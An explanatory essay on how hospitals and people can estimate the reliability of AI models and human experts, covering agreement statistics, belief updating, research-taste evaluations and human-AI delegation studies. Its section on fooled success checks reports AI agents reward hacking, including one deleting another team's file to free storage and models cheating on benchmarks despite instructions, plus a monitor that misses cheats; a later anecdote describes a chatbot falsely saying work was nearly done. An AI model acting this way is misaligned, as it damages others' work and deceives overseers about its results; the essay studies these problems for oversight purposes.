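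Suppose half the patients are ill, and A says "ill" while B and C say "healthy". A majority vote would choose "healthy". If A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, the chance of illness is 49%, so the second step credits A with 0.49 of a right answer and B and C with 0.51 each. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating accuracy without true answers requires a larger sample. With 1,000 scans, the estimate of A's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if biopsies had given the true answer for every scan. Matching that precision without biopsies would take about seven times as many scans.

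The controller needs a third reader to estimate the accuracy of a clinician and a model from how often they agree. If the two agree on 74% of scans, the controller has one equation with two unknowns, e₁ × e₂ = 0.48, where e is twice a reader's accuracy minus 1. One might be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, both might be right about 85% of the time, or one might be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. How often each reader labels a scan "ill" can add information if misses and false alarms are equally common, but in medicine they rarely are. If their rates can differ, there are five unknowns (the share of patients who are ill and two error rates for each reader) and only three independent frequencies to estimate them from. With a third reader, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

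The third reader's mistakes have to be independent of the other readers' mistakes, and a second model's may not be. Suppose the clinician is right 90% of the time and two models are each right 80% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the models agree on 68% of scans. If they learned from similar data, they might agree on 90%, and the method would rate the models at 95% and the clinician at 77%. If the second model were an exact copy of the first, the method would rate both models as perfect and the clinician at 74%. A hospital that graded its readers this way could replace the clinician, its best reader, because the two models make the same mistakes.

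Hard cases also make errors coincide. If three readers are right on every scan in the easy half and on 60% of those in the hard half, their overall accuracy is 80%, but the method estimates it at 86%. A controller that can recognize hard scans should therefore apply the method to them separately. Adding a fourth reader provides a partial check, because there are then six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, and a pair that agrees too often will not fit. But if the fourth reader is as accurate as the others on both easy and hard scans, all pairs will agree equally often, and the incorrect estimate of 86% will still fit the agreement rates perfectly.

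### Trusting reports that fit one's beliefs

A controller that has its own opinions can judge a source's reliability by comparing each report with them. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) calls this *expectation-based* updating and compares it with *outcome-based* updating, which happens only once the truth is known. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives a pregnancy test as an example of outcome-based updating, since definite results eventually show whether the test was right. Scientists use expectation-based updating when they rate a colleague by whether the colleague's claims seem correct to them. Goldman's novice can't use this method because the novice has no opinions to compare the claims with.

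Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). Before the model reports, the controller is 80% sure that a patient is ill.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is strong |
|---|---|
| The model says "ill", truth unknown | 60% |
| The model says "healthy", truth unknown | 34% |
| The model turns out to be right | 64% |
| The model turns out to be wrong | 17% |

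If the controller is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, the first two rows are sound Bayesian updating, though it takes three or four such reports to give about as much information as one outcome. The main argument for judging reports by their plausibility is that outcomes may never come, and a controller that ignores plausibility loses evidence. For example, if a model finds a tumor in a blank image, the hospital can trust it less without waiting for a biopsy.

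A controller whose own beliefs are wrong may misjudge a strong model. Suppose the controller is always 80% sure but right only 40% of the time. A strong model will then contradict it on 58% of patients. If they disagree on six of the first ten patients, the controller puts the chance that the model is strong at 9%, even though the model is usually right when they disagree.

In simulations with agents that otherwise reasoned optimally, Hahn and colleagues found that misjudging the quality of evidence makes beliefs less accurate. In some conditions, no strategy for estimating quality helped. In others, the agents reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging the evidence. For example, someone who thinks a source is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, will still reach the truth after enough independent reports, only more slowly.

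An invented example shows how every strategy could fail. A laboratory test is right 80% of the time, unless someone has reversed its labels, in which case it is wrong 80% of the time. The two cases are equally likely. One doctor is 80% sure that the patient is ill and another is 20% sure. The laboratory repeats the test three times, with independent errors, and gets "ill" each time. If the doctors calculate correctly, neither becomes more or less sure that the patient is ill, however often the laboratory repeats the test, because the results don't show whether the labels are reversed.

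Doctors do worse if they take a shortcut and update their belief about the patient and their trust in the test separately after every result, forgetting that the two are connected. The first doctor's belief raises their trust, the extra trust strengthens the belief, and after three results they are 93% sure that the patient is ill. The second doctor ends up 7% sure after the same three results, so the two disagree more than they did at the start.

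A hospital can get much of the benefit at less risk by investigating cases with implausible reports. An investigation may produce an outcome, which does not depend on the controller's prior beliefs. The hospital should also investigate some plausible reports, or it will find errors only in reports that seemed implausible.

### Success checks that agents can fool

A faulty success check can be worse than no outcome, because the controller learns from a wrong result as if it were correct. In *reward hacking*, an AI agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have recorded this as a success.

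That case comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. Among Google's models, it was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and, as Faisal reports, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the two OpenAI models means little, but the spread among Google's is too large to dismiss. A controller therefore can't assume that models from the same company are equally honest.

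Cheating can make a controller rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A does 70% of its tasks properly and never cheats, while agent B does 50% properly and passes the check on another 30% by cheating. Their recorded success rates are 70% for A and 80% for B, and more tasks only make the controller more confident that B is better. Ranking agents by how rarely they cheat would not solve this, since an agent that fails every task without cheating has a cheating rate of zero. The controller needs to know the share of tasks that each agent does properly.

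In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs one by one to measure how often 22 models passed tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark and how often they did so without cheating. Without any instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but a few models cheated more when told not to.

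Auditing every run is laborious, but a controller can learn a lot from a random sample. In the example above, 30 of every 80 passes by agent B are cheats, so a thorough audit of ten passes would find at least one cheat 99% of the time. Automated audits take less work but are less thorough. The British government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating and warns that the model may miss cases, so the rates it found are lower bounds. Agents that cheat in ways the monitor can't detect keep the credit for those passes, so the hospital should have people re-examine some of the runs that the monitor cleared.

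### Work that only experts can grade

For some work, expert opinion is the only check available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by a language model, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. To find out how much these scores could be trusted, Baig and colleagues compared them with the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion.

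At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test keeps 92 pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed models' estimates by up to 25 points.

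In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other. The reply was that a fairer conclusion might indeed be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The 77% also describes only the clearest pairs, so it does not show that experts can reliably rank research proposals in general.

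It is also a rate of agreement, which the earlier formula shows is not enough to determine anyone's accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better and that everyone's errors are independent. If the researchers' recorded choices were always right, the outside researchers would be 77% accurate and Fable 5 would be 60% accurate. If the outside researchers were always right, the recorded choices would be 77% accurate and Fable 5 about 69%. Measuring how often Fable 5 agrees with the outside researchers would distinguish these cases, as adding the third reader did for the scans. But if researchers share fashions and blind spots, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

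With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score from about 40% to 60%. Fable 5's score, which Baig and colleagues describe as narrowly above chance, is at the top edge of that range, and every other model they tested is inside it. The test therefore can't rank models whose scores are this close.

The findings are different when experiments supply the score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Over all eight problems combined, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed a baseline made up of the best human expert for each problem. Its advantage was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests measure different skills, so the results do not conflict. But only *TasteVal* can show that a model is better than the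 experts, because in the other test a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them even when it was right.

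## How well people judge who is competent

In most workplaces, the controller is a person who decides from memory and general impressions whether to trust a model. In experiments, people in this position can learn a party's success rate quite well if they see many results on one kind of task. They are much worse at predicting which cases a party will get wrong, even when they are that party.

### Learning how good an adviser is

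Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, had 25 people bet on forecasters in a simulated stock market while in a brain scanner. On each of 176 trials, the participant bet for or against one forecaster, saw the forecaster predict whether an asset would rise or fall, and then saw what the asset did. A correct bet won $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The researchers presented four forecasters as people and four as algorithms. Each had a fixed chance of being right, between 30% and 70%, that didn't depend on what the asset was doing.

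Participants learned which forecasters were good, and overall they treated people and algorithms alike. But they did not rely on results alone. In the model that best fit their bets, they updated their opinion of a forecaster twice, first when they saw the forecast, according to whether they agreed with it, and again when they saw whether it was right. This combines the expectation-based and outcome-based updating of the last section. In this game the first update was a mistake, because once the outcome is known, the participant's own opinion adds no information about the forecaster's skill.

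The mistake can be large. In the last section's example, the controller was 80% sure that a patient was ill, and a correct diagnosis, whether "ill" or "healthy", raised the chance that the model was strong from 50% to 64%. A controller who updates twice will put the chance at 73% if the model correctly said "ill" and at 48% if it correctly said "healthy", so a model that correctly contradicts the controller loses trust.

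Boorman and colleagues' participants treated the human forecasters in much this way. They gave a person substantial credit for a correct forecast they agreed with, but hardly any for a correct forecast they disagreed with. Agreement made little difference to the credit they gave algorithms. Participants also seem to have punished algorithms more for some wrong forecasts, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they had agreed with these forecasts. Even the result for correct forecasts is only just statistically significant.

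Updating twice may also have been more reasonable than it looks. The researchers told participants that the forecasters had tried to track the asset. If that had been true, a forecaster who was right when the evidence pointed the other way might only have been lucky.

People can also learn to ignore a misleading reputation. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, participants watched several algorithms make mistakes on a simple attention task. Their questionnaire answers soon matched each algorithm's actual reliability, and they stopped considering how credible it was supposed to be.

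### From one task to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed people how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model could partly predict the changes people did make from the text of the two questions.

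People who generalize from a few answers can get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a short trial, a user might give the first model only arithmetic questions and the second model all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, and the second only two thirds. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively if people cannot infer where it is reliable.

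Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When trusting a wrong answer counted as much as rejecting a right one, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When the scoring was weighted for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest. They conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious.

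This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. With those weights, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. So people were only about 2 percentage points more confident in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong than in Alpaca, a far weaker model, on the questions Alpaca got wrong. The researchers also predicted people's beliefs from the survey rather than observing anyone use the models. The study is good evidence that people can't easily tell where a strong model will fail, but it gives little reason to prefer a weak one.

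Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identify one source of these mistakes. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of how ChatGPT had done. The average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right. But they expected ChatGPT to get about 90% right on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest, when it was no more likely to fail on the hard problems.

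New evidence did not correct this. By the paper's estimates, learning that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem raised people's expectations about 13 points more than learning it had solved an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*. In effect, people apply something like the Rasch formula, judging each task's difficulty by how hard humans find it. A controller who does this tends to give all the work to whichever party seems more capable.

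To test this, researchers had 117 people each assign 60 problems to either a human or an AI. After each choice, participants immediately learned whether the chosen party was right. People got 78% right on one half of the problems and 23% on the other, while the AI got 66% right on both. For one group, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed every human reference. At the end, participants chose a party for each kind of problem.

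| Final choice | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| Human for easy problems, AI for hard ones (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

Some of the wrong choices came from bad luck rather than poor judgment. Someone who tried each party on 15 of the easy problems and chose the one with the better record would make the best choice about 77% of the time and pick the AI the other 23%, so the black-box group did almost as well as the evidence allowed. The mistake also did fairly little harm, since giving everything to the AI gets 66% right, compared with 72% for the best choice.

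Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its useless answers. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, the chatbot might make a mistake a person could make, such as explaining where to install one, or a mistake a person would not make, such as giving advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw mistakes a person would not make, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw humanlike mistakes. Few in either group went on to use the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people).

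Dreyfuss and Raux treat this as a misjudgment, because the chatbot is highly accurate overall and both kinds of answer are equally useless. But a strange answer can still be stronger evidence against the chatbot, because it might be a sign of a fault that affects many other questions, and the parents couldn't rule that out.

### A newer test

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. A newer study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of projection in people's behavior. In it, 577 American adults saw how an AI tool had done on ten diagrams. The tool had made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

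Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy errors. People may therefore expect AI to find the same things hard that humans do, without acting much on that expectation, or the effect on bids may have been too small to detect.

The bids also suggest that people underreact to a track record. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, a chance at the reward would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Average bids therefore fell by 6 cents, while the value of that chance would have fallen by 20. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also depended on how much they trusted their own skill.

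### Knowing one's own limits

To hand over the right cases, people have to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people worked on classification tasks with an AI that was better at them. When the AI chose which cases to pass to a person, the two together beat the AI alone, but performance did not improve when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

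An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI has high confidence on 80 of 100 cases and gets 95% of those right. It has low confidence on the other 20 and gets half of them right. A person gets 90% right on the 50 cases that suit them and half right on the rest. Whether a case suits the person is unrelated to the AI's confidence on it.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 86 |
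| AI passes on the 20 cases it is unsure about | 90 |
| Person keeps the 50 cases that suit them | 88 |
| Person keeps 50 cases at random | 78 |

A person who can't tell which cases they handle well does worse by delegating half the work than by delegating all of it. The AI only has to identify the cases it handles poorly and pass them to someone who does better on them. Even a person who was right on 60% of those 20 cases would raise the total to 88. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the 2019 working paper on these experiments, similarly reports that the AI benefited even from working with people who performed poorly. Delegation by the AI would not work if its confidence were unrelated to its success.

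Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor delegation to a lack of *metaknowledge*, or knowledge of what one knows, and argue that people are unaware of this lack. A dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the result, because participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them and still delegated badly. If the metaknowledge explanation is right, telling clinicians to hand over the scans they would probably misread won't help much, because they don't know which scans those are.

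People may delegate better when they only have to notice that they have too much to do. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, participants followed moving targets on a screen. Alone, they chose to track 3.4 targets on average. With a computer partner, they tracked 2.4, left about one to the computer, and made fewer mistakes.

### Finding fault after a delay

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (March 2026), Parakh and Feigh studied people who had to learn from the result of a whole game. Participants commanded five aircraft in a naval battle. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI advised on defense and another on attack. The researchers analyzed data from 26 people, who played six games each.

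The best scores came from sending defenders late and a few at a time. The defense adviser recommended sending them immediately and together, so participants had the most to gain by overruling it. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, participants who kept the same overall strategy often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people struggled to tell which decisions had caused the failure and blamed the wrong adviser.

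The evidence for blame is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from participants' moves and did not analyze the questionnaires in which participants rated each adviser. They suggest participants may have held attackers back because the participants thought their own defense was too weak. If so, participants correctly identified the problem but chose a poor remedy. The statistical analysis is also hard to interpret, because it compares numbers of changes, and Parakh and Feigh describe no adjustment for how many games began with each timing.

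Six games of varying difficulty, each with up to seven linked decisions, provide little evidence about any one decision, so even a perfect learner might have done badly. The experiment shows fairly well that people changed something less important after losing, but it doesn't show that a bias made them do it.

### Poor results and poor judgment

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI teams did worse on average than their better member alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better and to gain accuracy when the human was. One natural explanation is that people fail to recognize when the AI is better.

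A poor team result doesn't prove this, though. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a clinician 70%, and the clinician knows both figures. If hospital rules require the clinician to decide a fifth of the scans unaided, the pair will be right 86% of the time, which is worse than the model alone, because the clinician can't act on that knowledge. A clinician who is free to use it might still lose accuracy by getting tired or misunderstanding the model's answer.

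The comparison can also be slightly unfair to the team, because the better of two records is often better partly by luck. If two parties are each right 80% of the time and each decides 100 cases, the better of their two records will average about 82%. A team that is also right 80% of the time will then seem to be about 2 points worse.

A good team result doesn't prove good judgment either. In Fügener and colleagues' experiments, the successful teams were those where people did not choose who decided. To measure judgment, researchers have to ask people how likely each party is to be right and compare their answers with the results, as Dreyfuss and Raux did.

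Later work is more mixed than the meta-analysis. Anthis and colleagues say that human-AI teams disappoint partly because people don't respond properly to AI errors. But Riedl and Weidmann found that people who could talk with a language model sometimes did better than the more accurate partner did alone, so the average from older experiments may not apply to newer ways of working with AI.

People may also keep using an AI after a serious failure without having misjudged it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (July 2026), an interview study, describes Rhonda, a small-business owner who asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Rhonda still valued it because she felt that using it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Other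 participants who felt more capable with AI also carried on after errors. They seem to have judged the AI on its suitability, which includes what they gained from it, and not only on its reliability. The study relied on their own accounts, so they may have estimated those gains incorrectly.

### Responsibility in teams

When a team fails, a controller may learn little about competence from people's judgments of who was responsible. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) showed 50 people simulations of 16 car trips in which the car did not reach a workplace in time. A woman called Jane shared the driving with an AI, and each knew about obstacles the other did not. Partway through, Jane decided who would drive the rest of the way, so she was both a driver and the controller.

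On average, participants held Jane more responsible than the AI. They blamed her more when her choice was bad given what she knew at the time, which seems fair. When two trips differed only in whether the other choice would have succeeded, participants held Jane about 6 points more responsible on a 100-point scale if it would have, with a plausible range from −1 to 14. People may therefore take little account of what would have happened otherwise.

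Participants' average judgments of the AI correlated strongly (0.96) with how long it had driven, although the judgments varied little. A controller that learned from such judgments would come to rate whichever driver it used most as less competent.

People and language models also assign responsibility differently. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 55 stories about two people trying to lift a box. Suppose A can exert a force of 10 and uses 30% of it, while B can exert 5 and uses 60%. Each contributes 3, so a box that needs 8 stays on the ground. People blame A more for not trying harder. Three OpenAI models from 2024 assigned similar blame to partners who had contributed the same force.

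Neither answer helps much in deciding whom to send to lift the next such box. Only A could lift it alone, yet people blame A. Effort may still be worth tracking if it predicts how someone will behave or improve. The difference would also matter if a hospital used a language model to assess its staff, who might expect credit for effort but be credited only for output. Newer models may judge differently.

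### What helps people judge

Of the aids in these experiments, presenting the AI as a machine has the most direct support. It raised the share of people who made the best choice from 55% to 73%. The two groups were small, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also changed the AI's name, typing effect and wording at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

Having the AI choose which cases to pass on also worked in Fügener and colleagues' experiments, but it avoids the need for human judgment instead of improving it. Giving people a strategy for delegating was not enough.

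Parakh and Feigh suggest showing people how much each decision contributed to the result. This idea still needs testing, and it requires software that has already solved the credit-assignment problem. They also showed half of their participants the advisers' confidence, but pooled the two groups in their analysis, so the study doesn't show whether seeing it helped.

Anthis and colleagues suggest making an AI's limits easier to learn, even if those limits are unlike a person's. They note that people readily rely on calculators, even though a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at conversation. A hospital could do this by telling clinicians which kinds of scan the model misreads, if its failures follow a pattern simple enough to describe.
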